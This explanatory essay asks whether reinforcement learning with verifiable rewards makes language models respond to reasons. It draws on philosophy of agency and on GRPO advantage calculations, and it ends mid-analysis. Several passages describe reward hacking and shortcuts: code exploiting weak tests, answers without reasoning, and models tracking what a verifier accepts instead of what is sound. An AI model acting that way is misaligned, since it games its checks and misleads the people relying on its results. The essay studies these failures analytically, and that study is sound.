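# Does Rewarding Correct Answers Make Language Models More Responsive to Reasons?

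## Training on correct answers and responding to reasons

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before answering. Since 2024, developers have trained them largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and an update makes successful attempts more likely. Scores in mathematics and programming have risen steeply under this training. It is less clear what the models learn from it, because a model can reach a correct answer in more than one way.

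Suppose two models are asked how many chairs are in a hall with six rows of seven, and both answer 42. The first does so because the premises imply it. The second does so because 42 was usually the answer to questions about chairs in halls in its training data, and the numbers in the question make no difference to what it writes. A program that compares each answer with 42 passes both models, so this question can't distinguish them. A question about seven rows of seven would, because the first model would answer 49 and the second would still answer 42.

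### How the training works

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It starts from a *base model*, the model as it was before this reinforcement learning. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing practice problems automatically, describes the training loop. Each question comes with a *verifier*, a program that checks whether a solution is correct. The model writes several solutions to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the solutions that passed more probable and those that failed less probable, so that over many rounds the model tends to produce more solutions that pass.

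*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several kinds of verifiers: software that checks mathematical answers symbolically, tests that run a piece of code, proof checkers, database lookups for factual questions, and wins or losses in games. They differ in how much of the model's output they check. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so the justification itself has to be valid. An answer matcher checks only the final number, and the text before it, which may run to many pages, could contain anything.

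The best-documented early example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without first training it on worked examples. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The update reinforced or suppressed each response to a degree that depended on its *advantage*, a measure of how its reward compared with the average for the 16 responses to the same question. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. Accuracy meant a correct final answer or, in programming problems, code that passed a set of tests. Format chiefly meant placing the reasoning between designated tags.

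A model's *trace*, or chain of thought, is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on whether the trace was sound, so a trace with two mistakes that cancelled out earned as much as a correct derivation. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to grade the trace because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, because they had seen models exploit flaws in these networks during large-scale training. R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

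DeepSeek trained the finished R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before the reinforcement learning, and later added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also rewarded traces that kept to a single language, since R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese, and used a safety model to grade the whole response, including the trace. Neither the language reward nor the safety model checked whether the steps in the trace supported the conclusion.

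### From o1 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI drew public attention to this style of model with o1, released on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time that OpenAI had published hardly any explicit information about the training, and that observers suspected human-produced examples of step-by-step reasoning had played a part.

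The name RLVR dates from the same year. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 papers: DeepSeekMath, which introduced the training algorithm that R1 later used, and Tülu 3, a project on openly documented models, which introduced the term. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and gave other laboratories a detailed recipe. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher called the model "quite influential" among people working on AI.

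As of late 2026, training of this kind is an ordinary stage in building a reasoning model. Bista's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, covers the general subject as well as reasoning models and verifier-based objectives. Open projects publish their full training recipes. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes one for small and medium-sized models, which learn first from a stronger model's outputs, then from preferences between responses, and finally from verifiable rewards. The Olmo project also released versions trained with large-scale reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as in R1-Zero, so that researchers could study the reward's effect largely on its own.

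### Receptivity and reactivity

A *reason* here is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action. For example, if a hall has six rows of seven chairs, that is a reason to believe it has 42 chairs. *Reason-responsiveness* is the capacity to recognise reasons and let them determine what one concludes or does, across a range of situations.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most developed account of this capacity in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998). They divide the capacity into *receptivity*, which is recognising reasons, and *reactivity*, which is choosing in accordance with the reasons recognised. They set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity.

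Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, restate the two conditions precisely. Both concern what would happen in other circumstances if the same mechanism were at work. The mechanism is whatever process in the agent actually produced the action. It is regularly receptive if there are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it, and if those situations form an understandable pattern. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50, but would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it if it had cost $5 million. If you would not have recognised a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason too, then your recognising it at $5 million looks like a fluke. The mechanism is weakly reactive if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise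 for that reason.

Receptivity and reactivity can each fail while the other works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes Matilda, who is thoroughly enjoying a waltz when she hears that her mother has been badly hurt and needs her. She sees that she ought to stop, and might even say so, but she keeps waltzing, so she is receptive to this reason without being reactive to it.

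Todd and Tognazzini describe the opposite case. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend and cannot recognise your pain as a reason against it. He does recognise that a slap would hurt Jessica, and he refrains from slapping her for that reason, so he can act on the reasons he recognises. Tony is meant as a counterexample because he seems to satisfy both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, yet it seems wrong to blame him for not acting on a reason he could not see. Whether or not that is right about blame, the case shows that someone's recognition of reasons can look normal overall and still have a local gap. Similarly, a model could handle a thousand word problems properly and still fail to recognise one kind of condition.

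Fischer and Ravizza defend the single-case standard for reactivity by arguing that a mechanism able to react to any reason can react to all of them, a claim that many commentators have rejected. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left his house in ten years but would leave it if it were on fire. Under the single-case standard, his response to the fire is enough to make Fred reactive. Fischer concedes that the case is hard and is open to a graded version of the standard, in which a response to extreme circumstances alone would count for little. A graded notion is also more useful for asking whether training has increased a capacity, since a capacity that is simply present or absent can hardly increase.

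Fischer and Ravizza were trying to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do, and not all of their account applies to a machine solving equations. They require that some of the reasons an agent can recognise be moral ones, and that the mechanism be the agent's own. Neither requirement has much bearing on whether a model's answer depends on the premises of a problem. The structure of their account does apply to reasons for belief, if concluding otherwise replaces doing otherwise. Receptivity fails when a condition stated in the problem makes no difference to the model's working. Reactivity fails when the working takes the condition into account and reaches the right result, but the model then gives a different final answer. Saying that a model recognises a reason in this sense is a claim about how its processing depends on its input, not about whether it is conscious.

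Some philosophers already apply the account to language models. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that current models show some reasons-responsiveness, citing how they weigh honesty against helpfulness when the two conflict. She adopts the weak version, which requires only that an agent recognise a sufficient reason and act on it in at least one alternative scenario. Fischer and Ravizza considered that standard too weak for moral responsibility, because someone with a very limited or even insane pattern of sensitivity to reasons could meet it. Sekatskaya's examples also concern finished models, so even if she is right, they don't show which part of training produced the capacity.

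### Conforming to reasons and responding to them

A juror who decides by tossing a coin may vote to acquit a defendant whom the evidence clears. Her verdict conforms to the reasons, because they support it, but she did not reach it by responding to them. Likewise, the model that answers 42 out of habit gives the answer the reasons support without responding to those reasons.

Philosophers of action usually explain the difference by causes. According to the standard theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, someone acts for a reason when the right mental states cause the action in the right way. The causes of a verdict or a model's answer are not easy to observe, so most of the evidence has to be indirect. According to the encyclopedia's main entry on compatibilism, if an agent would have behaved differently given different reasons, that is evidence that the actual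 behaviour was also a response to reasons. This evidence is not conclusive, because someone who has memorised the answers for five, six and seven rows will pass a test on those three and fail on eight.

### Two hypotheses

One view of outcome-rewarded training is that models learn to use reasons because doing so helps them reach correct answers. Training questions vary, so a model that always gives the same answer will get nearly all of them wrong. A procedure that keeps earning reward across thousands of different problems probably has to use the information in each problem, so rewarding correct answers indirectly selects for working from the premises. *DeepSeek-R1* interprets its results in roughly this way. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer responses, with more checking and more exploration of alternatives, and the paper concludes that the right incentives were enough for the model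 to develop better strategies without anyone teaching it how to reason.

The rival view is that models learn *shortcuts*, ways of earning reward that do not depend on what makes the answer correct, simply because those shortcuts are rewarded. The verifier rewards a correct answer however the model produced it, so a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns full reward a quarter of the time. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports a mild example in which a model rewarded for a correct answer in the specified format began giving the answer early, without detailed reasoning. This shows that a model can stop writing out its reasoning when only the answer and format are rewarded. It does not quite show that the answers had stopped depending on the questions, since a model can do some of its computing without writing it down.

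Shortcuts differ from *reward hacking*, though the two are easy to confuse. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a gap between what the verifier accepts and what the task requires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names a single failure mode for RLVR, in which solutions pass verification without being correct, as when code exploits weak tests. Such a *false positive* is a real danger, but the habitual 42 is not one, because the answer is right. The model has still learned a habit that will produce wrong answers in the next hall, so a perfect answer matcher would not settle the dispute.

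Both hypotheses predict a higher score on ordinary problems. The score does rule out blind guessing, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model that guessed would not get 77.9% of them right. Familiarity with the standard types of competition problem is a more plausible shortcut, and we can't tell from the score alone how much it contributed.

Both hypotheses can also be true of the same model in different domains, so a single verdict on the whole model would miss the difference. For example, a model might work from the premises in algebra, where its training problems were varied and their answers hard to guess, but write code that merely satisfies the tests in a domain where the tests covered few cases.

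Whether training makes a model *more* responsive to reasons depends on how the model compares with itself before that training. A base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, much of it argument and explanation, so it may respond to many reasons before any reinforcement learning. Only the difference between the trained model and the base model can be attributed to the reward. R1-Zero allows a fairly clean comparison because it differs from its base model only by reinforcement learning. The comparison is harder to interpret for R1 because DeepSeek also gave it examples of human-style reasoning, which could have produced some of the same changes.

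## Can a capacity shaped by reward count as responding to reasons?

Comparing a model before and after training can show what reward changed, but not whether the change amounts to responding to reasons. One might doubt that reward could produce responsiveness to reasons, since it strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more hopeful account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), arguing that reinforcement is one way an internal state becomes a reason for what a creature does.

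### How reinforcement recruits an internal state

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the problem Dretske wanted to solve. Fred walks from the living room to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there, but also because nerve impulses make his muscles contract. If biology can fully explain his movements, his belief seems to add nothing to the explanation.

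Dretske's solution separates what triggers a behaviour from what explains why the trigger has that effect. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he illustrates the difference with a computer. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its *structuring causes*. Biological events trigger people's behaviour, but what their internal states represent can help to explain why those events cause that behaviour.

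His main example is an animal in training. A rat lives in a box with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever delivers food only when the light is on. As Lockery and Stich describe it, the process has four steps:

1. Before training, the light already produces some internal state in the rat, which Dretske labels C. This state *indicates* the light, which means only that the two reliably go together, as a wide tree ring goes with a year of strong growth. C has no effect on the lever.
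2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives.
3. As this happens again and again, C gradually comes to cause lever-pressing. If the food had not depended on the light, C would not have gained this control.
4. C now controls the pressing because of what it indicates, so it has acquired the *function* of indicating the light. For Dretske, that makes it a representation of the light, and a belief or something close to one.

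The last step matters because it makes error possible, which a correlation alone does not: something with a function can fail to perform it. For example, if a faulty nerve sets off C in the dark, the rat has got something wrong.

We can tell a similar story about a language model. Suppose some pattern of activity in the base model accompanies problems about equal groups, such as rows of chairs. The answer usually passes the check when the pattern leads the model to multiply and usually fails when it leads the model to add. Training therefore strengthens the pattern's connection to multiplying and weakens its connection to adding. On Dretske's account, the pattern would come to represent equal groups, and this would help to explain why the model multiplies.

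Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that the content comes too late to explain anything. C gains the function of indicating the light only once it already causes the pressing, so C's earlier correlation with the light, rather than this function, created the causal connection. This is a problem for Dretske's theory of mind, but it matters less for the question about training, where the earlier correlation is what we want to know about.

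Another of Ludwig's objections is more serious here. A belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who thinks you insulted her might insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on her temperament and her other beliefs and desires. Conditioning ties one state to one kind of output, and Ludwig doubts that it could give a state the flexible role that beliefs have. A premise has no fixed use either. The fact that each row has seven chairs is a reason to multiply in one problem, to divide in another and to do nothing in a third. If reinforcement had merely tied the phrase to multiplication, the result would be closer to a reflex than to an appreciation of reasons.

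### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's account to artificial systems. He uses a bird that learns to eat red pellets, and reduces the account to three conditions: an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. (Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and he thought that nothing artificial could. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own book mentions learning in artificial networks.)

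Butlin thinks Dretske's three conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by comparing its guess about each picture with the correct label and adjusting its connections. Patterns of activity in AlexNet correlate with pictures of pandas, and they produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it pursues no goal, and Butlin doesn't consider it an agent. A base model learns to predict the next word through much the same kind of correction. If Dretske's conditions were enough, the base model would already have the relevant kind of internal states, and reinforcement learning could at most add to them.

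Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that the system learns to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. He explains this with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves this estimate in the direction of

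R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. An action that earns nothing by itself can gain value this way if it leads somewhere promising, so credit for a reward passes back through the actions that led to it. AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

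According to Butlin, models trained only to predict text also fail this test, because their predictions in training don't affect what they read next. To choose one word for the sake of later words, a model would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way to evaluate whole sequences. RLVR, which got its name two years after Butlin wrote this, seems to supply both. Each word the model writes in its trace becomes part of the input for the next, and the verifier evaluates the result. Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, a similar method in which a system runs through complete episodes and records how much reward followed each action.

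The same training can also be described in a way that makes the model look less like an agent. Butlin says that systems for solving *bandit problems* are generally not agents. In a bandit problem, a system learns which of several options yields the most reward, while its situation never changes. RLVR looks similar if a whole response counts as one output, since the model's response to one question has no effect on the next question. The word-by-word description seems more accurate, because the model reads its own earlier words as it writes. Still, it is a little uncomfortable that whether the model counts as an agent depends on what one counts as a single action.

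Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that an agent in this minimal sense acts for reasons only if it uses a model of its environment to perform *forward search*. His earlier paper describes one such system, R-Max, which keeps a table of where each action leads and another of how rewarding each situation is. Before acting, it calculates the consequences of its options several steps ahead and picks the action that begins the best sequence. R-Max therefore selects an action partly by using a representation of its consequences. A Q-learner has only a stored score that sums up past experience, which seems further from acting for a reason.

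*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that any agent must be able to model the outcomes of its possible actions, but *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even learners with no model of the world can have something like the intentions behind fast, automatic human behaviour.

A written trace can look much like forward search. A model working on an equation might try a substitution, reach a contradiction, and go back to try something else. Here the "environment" is whatever follows from the premises, and the model works out where a step leads before it settles on an answer. In 2022, Butlin imagined a similar case, a chatbot that predicted how a user would respond to each thing it might say. He thought it could act instrumentally if it also evaluated those possible futures and used the evaluations to choose.

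So a trace could probably meet the condition, as long as the search determines the answer. If the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote beforehand, the trace only resembles a search, and something else selected the answer. The condition doesn't require writing. A model might do some of its searching internally, so the absence of a trace would not show that no search took place.

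### Sound steps and accepted steps

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, found a difficulty in the rat's training that also applies to verifiers. In his version of the apparatus, the experimenter closes a switch. This turns on the light and closes a second switch that connects the lever to the food. After training, the rat's internal state correlates with the light being on, but it correlates equally well with both switches being closed and with the lever now producing food when pressed. Dretske needs the state's function to single out one of these as what it represents. Stich accepts excluding remote candidates such as the city's power grid, but he can't see how to choose between the light and the food.

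This is closely related to the *disjunction problem*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs cause a certain mental state in someone, and foxes also cause it in bad light. We would like to say the state means *dog*, and that she makes a mistake when she sees a fox. But we could just as well say it means *dog or fox*, in which case she is right both times. We can't decide between these descriptions from the causes alone.

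These philosophers weren't writing about verifiers, but the same problem arises for RLVR. If the verifier accepts a solution exactly when all its steps are sound, an internal state that comes to control which steps the model writes could represent either *this step follows from the premises* or *the verifier will accept this step*. Every reward in the model's history fits both descriptions, so we can't use that history to determine which is correct. The difference would become visible only if the model encountered an unsound step that the verifier accepts. Writing that step would be a mistake if the model tracks soundness, but not if it tracks acceptance.

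Soundness and acceptance rarely coincide that perfectly in practice, because many verifiers check only the final answer. Stich describes a similar mixed case, in which birds learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies and so also avoid viceroys, which look similar but don't taste foul. Where there are no viceroys, the state that makes a bird avoid butterflies indicates monarchs, but where both are common, it indicates only *monarch or viceroy*, because the bird can't tell them apart. Stich then imagines viceroys becoming gradually rarer across a region, and he finds no principled point at which the state begins to indicate monarchs alone. The parallel isn't exact, since the bird mistakes viceroys for monarchs, whereas in training it is the verifier that accepts unsound work. But there may likewise be no sharp limit on how much unsound work a verifier can accept before a model's internal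 state stops indicating soundness.

What the model learns in such cases also depends on which internal states the base model already has. It might have a state that correlates fairly well with soundness. If it has none that correlates with the blind spots of a particular verifier, and those blind spots are rare, training will probably recruit the state that tracks soundness. If the blind spots are common and easy to recognise, using a state that tracks them will earn more reward, and training should favour it. So the two hypotheses are not always equally likely, even though we can't decide between them just from knowing that training rewarded correct answers.

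Some philosophers try to solve the disjunction problem by saying that only causes operating under normal conditions determine what a state means, so a fox at dusk wouldn't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution has won general agreement. Appealing to normal conditions would be little help with verifiers anyway, because soundness and acceptance occur together under the normal conditions of training.

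### Competence with a reason

Even if a model tracks soundness, it could still be following reasons without responding to them in the full sense. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, begins with a simple account on which you respond to a reason if the consideration that justifies your action also motivates it. Kant's shopkeeper poses a problem for this account. He always charges fair prices and takes care to find out what is fair, but only because a reputation for fairness is good for business.

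One might reply that fairness motivates the shopkeeper only as a means to profit, so Safaei also uses a case from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa in which the motive is not a means to anything else. Jean's friend has missed her bus and will be late for an important meeting. Jean gives her a lift to spare her the embarrassment, and this is what Jean has most reason to do. But Jean might have done the same even if something more important had counted against it. If so, it is partly luck that her motive matched the balance of reasons.

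Safaei concludes, following Errol Lord and others, that responding to a reason means exercising a competence, which is knowing how to use that reason. This doesn't require any belief about reasons. Most children can respond to reasons before they have the concept of a reason, and you can bake an excellent pie while believing that it is terrible. Similarly, a model might use a premise competently without being able to explain why it matters, or explain why it matters and still fail to use it.

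On this view, a single correct answer is weak evidence. Someone who knows how to use the fact that each row has seven chairs will use it when the question depends on it and ignore it when the question is about the height of the ceiling. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) makes a similar point using cognitive scientists' distinction between performance and competence. A model may succeed because it has seen the test questions before, or because a superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

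### Reward as the wrong kind of reason

The shopkeeper example also raises a more general worry about reward. Suppose someone offers you $1,000 to believe that a hall with six rows of seven chairs has 50 chairs. The offer gives you a reason to want the belief, and perhaps to try to acquire it, but it has no bearing on how many chairs there are. Philosophers call such incentives the *wrong kind of reason* for belief. If training teaches a model to reach whatever conclusions are rewarded, then the model seems to be like someone who forms a belief for the money, and it is only luck that the rewarded conclusions are usually true.

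The obvious reply is that reward shapes the model during training but need not be something the model weighs when it answers. A child who earns a gold star for every correct sum may learn to add well, and years later she won't be thinking about stars when she checks a restaurant bill. In Dretske's terms, the stars are part of the structuring cause, because they help explain why the numbers on the bill now lead her to the right total. The numbers themselves trigger her answer. Similarly, past rewards could help explain how a model came to use the premises without being among the things it takes into account.

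Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, defends a view on which agents are less able to move beyond reward. A reinforcement learner gets its aims from its reward function, and it can't revise that function by learning, because the function sets the standard by which it learns. If the function rewards cheese and not grapes, the agent might choose grapes out of ignorance or by accident, but not knowingly and competently. Sripada concludes that such agents are not morally responsible for what they do. But if the same reasoning applied to RLVR, every competent model would be like Kant's shopkeeper, because it would follow the premises only as long as doing so was rewarded.

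This argument assumes that a trained system aims at whatever its training rewarded, but there are grounds to doubt this. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal among the dogmas of their field. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the *redescription fallacy*, which is to infer from a language model's initial training on prediction that it only predicts words. A training objective does not fully describe what the resulting system does. It would be the same mistake to infer from the reinforcement of rewarded responses that a model seeks only reward.

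A model could still learn to weigh reward, by predicting what the checker will accept and choosing its answer on that basis, much as the shopkeeper weighs profit. Whether a given model does this is an empirical question. We could test the shopkeeper by seeing what he charges when fair prices stop being good for business.

### Sceptics and defenders

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide the outputs of language models. His main subject is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning that an agent's states must be about something for the agent itself. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position, even when they write out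 intermediate steps. A reasoning model may generate several solutions and select one by its likelihood, its consistency with the others or an external score, but in his view it doesn't evaluate reasons as reasons.

Some of this argument relies on a description of training that doesn't fit RLVR. Keshet describes models that learn to predict human text and never sample from their own outputs during training. He infers that the training objective captures regularities in language use rather than truth. RLVR trains a model on solutions it has sampled itself, and a verifier that checks for correct answers makes the objective depend on truth, though only the truth of the final answer.

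Keshet's point about intrinsic intentionality doesn't depend on those details, and Dretske disagrees with it. Dretske agreed that a thermostat gets its function from the people who built it, but he thought the rat's internal state comes to be about the light through the rat's own learning, without anyone interpreting it. If Dretske is right, a model's learning might do the same for its internal states, but if Keshet is right, learning is irrelevant to whether those states have intrinsic intentionality.

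In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that reasoning models do some of what humans do when they reason. These models can write out possible steps, test them, find their own errors and build on what they have written. Kempt and Lavie accept that language models lack understanding in any philosophically demanding sense, and that the models' reasoning is brittle because it lacks common sense and any grounding in the world. But they think that the phrase "stochastic parrot", a metaphor for systems that recombine words without understanding them, suited earlier language models and does not suit reasoning models.

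Part of this disagreement is about how strictly to define *reasoning*, and no experiment on RLVR can settle that. If a model passed every test anyone could devise, Keshet could still say that its outputs meant nothing to the model itself, and Kempt and Lavie could still call what it does reasoning.

Behavioural tests also cannot show whether a model's history matters, although we can find out how its developer trained it. Butlin considers a system that learns, by copying, to reproduce everything a reinforcement learning agent does. He says that the copy is not an agent, because the process that shaped it was not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Some developers do train models to imitate a stronger model's responses, so on his view, two models that behave identically could differ in whether they act at all.

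### Three marks of responding to reasons

Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a model's answers depend on the considerations that make them correct. Millière and Buckner recommend carefully controlled tests on new material, and interventions inside the model to find out what causes its behaviour. The arguments above suggest three things to look for.

The answer should change when the reasons change. If the hall gains a seventh row, for example, the answer should go from 42 to 49. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats adaptation as the most important feature of agents and connects it with acting for reasons. The new answer must also be correct. A model that switches from 42 to 50 has detected a change but hasn't shown that it can use the change correctly. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether receptivity or reactivity has failed.

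The answer should also stay the same when only irrelevant features change, such as the colour of the chairs or the name of the town. A model that always answers 42 will pass this test, and one that reacts to every new detail may sometimes pass the previous test, so neither test is very informative alone. Researchers have run many perturbation studies of both kinds.

Finally, the answer should still follow the reasons when the rewarded answer is incorrect. A wrong answer key should test this. Altering the hall doesn't, because a good verifier would reward 49 for seven rows, so a model that tracks acceptance would change its answer as readily as one that tracks soundness. Suppose the key gives 36 for the original hall because someone multiplied six by six. A model that tracks soundness will answer 42, while one that tracks acceptance will answer 36 if it has information about what the key contains.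 Without that information, both would answer 42, and the test wouldn't distinguish them.

The timing of such a test also matters. If training keeps rewarding 36, almost any learner will eventually give that answer, even one that began by following the premises. The model's response when it first discovers the error is therefore better evidence of what its earlier training taught it than its response after a thousand more rewards, which mostly reflects the faulty key.

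## What the training rule reinforces

How rewards change a model depends on the rule that turns them into updates. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO is simple enough that we can calculate which kinds of trace it reinforces on average. The calculation gives a reason to expect training to favour correct reasoning, but it also shows when training will favour a shortcut more.

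### The group-relative advantage

GRPO calculates the advantage of response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the mean reward of its group (all the responses to the same question), and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. An earlier method, PPO, compared each reward with a prediction from a second neural network. GRPO uses the group's own average for the comparison, so developers don't have to train that second network.

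With G responses in the group, the update moves the model's parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

Here π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the model writes response yᵢ to question q, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | q) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The update therefore makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version.

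Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the advantage takes a simpler form when each response either passes or fails. If n⁺ responses pass and n⁻ fail, each pass has an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺) and each failure has −√(n⁺/n⁻). In a group of 16 with eight passes, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one response passes, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly. The advantage depends only on the counts, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a careful derivation that passes in the same group.

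GRPO also applies the same advantage to every word of a response. If a response passes, the update reinforces its mistakes along with its sound steps, and if it fails, the update suppresses both. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the method is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain of reasoning matters. Much of this misplaced credit and blame averages out over many responses, because steps that help the model reach the answer appear more often in responses that pass. But a mistake that has no effect on the answer is equally common in passing and failing responses, so on average training makes it neither more nor less likely.

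### Why rewarding answers can favour correct traces

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO can reinforce correct reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answers. They call a trace correct if it sets out the necessary and accurate logic that leads to the true answer. A correct trace ends in a correct answer with probability α, and an incorrect trace does so with probability β. Their Theorem 1 states that if α is greater than β, correct traces have a positive expected advantage and incorrect traces a negative one, so GRPO makes correct traces more likely in the next round.

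The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the share of responses with correct traces. Since rewards are 1 or 0, the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Subtracting this mean and dividing by σ gives the expected advantages:

- correct traces: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- incorrect traces: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

The mean reward lies between α and β, the success rates of the two kinds of trace, so the kind that succeeds more often scores above the mean. Training reinforces correct traces because they reach the right answer more often than the average response. The proof also requires the rewards to vary and the group to be large enough for its average to be reliable.

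Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a model's traces are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and σ is √(0.41 × 0.59), or about 0.49. The expected advantage is then about +1.0 for correct traces and −0.43 for incorrect ones. An incorrect trace that ends in the right answer still has an advantage of about +1.2. The average for incorrect traces is negative only because four out of five of them end in a wrong answer.

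Wen and colleagues call the condition that α exceeds β the *Logic Prior* assumption. They make it because they believe a model learns enough knowledge and logic in its initial training for correct reasoning to reach the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. This seems plausible for most questions, because a valid derivation guarantees its conclusion, while a flawed one needs some luck to be right. A wrong answer after a correct trace is a failure of reactivity, and 1 − α measures how often this happens.

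Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be false. A base model may have biases or false beliefs that lead it to the right answer on some questions, and training would then reinforce them. They suspect this explains R1-Zero's poor readability and language mixing, but they don't test the idea, and a trace that mixes languages could still be logical.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger conclusion by treating the verifier as a noisy detector of good responses. In their model, bad responses eventually die out if the verifier is more likely to accept a good response than a bad one, and take over if it is less likely to. In the first case, noise only slows learning. They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy began to fall at about the predicted point.

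Their result also bears on reasoning, because an answer matcher is a noisy detector of valid reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. By that standard, even the habitual 42 is a false positive. If α and β are the rates at which the matcher accepts valid and flawed traces, Rad and colleagues' result would imply that flawed traces eventually disappear whenever α is greater than β. However, their model uses a single acceptance rate for all bad responses, and some flawed methods may reach the correct answer much more often than others.

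### A shortcut inside the average

Suppose that 10% of the traces in the example now use a shortcut that always gives the right answer to this question. Perhaps the model remembers the answer and writes irrelevant working around it. Another 30% of the traces are correct, and the remaining 60% contain ordinary errors. The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.49, and σ is about 0.50.

| Kind of trace | Share of responses | Chance of a correct answer | Expected advantage |
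|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 30% | 0.9 | +0.82 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 1.0 | +1.02 |
| Ordinary error | 60% | 0.2 | −0.58 |

The theorem still applies, with the shortcut counted as an incorrect trace. The incorrect traces together succeed with probability (0.10 + 0.12)/0.70, or about 0.31, well below 0.9. Their average advantage is about −0.35, as the theorem predicts. But that average combines errors that training suppresses with a shortcut that training reinforces more strongly than correct reasoning.

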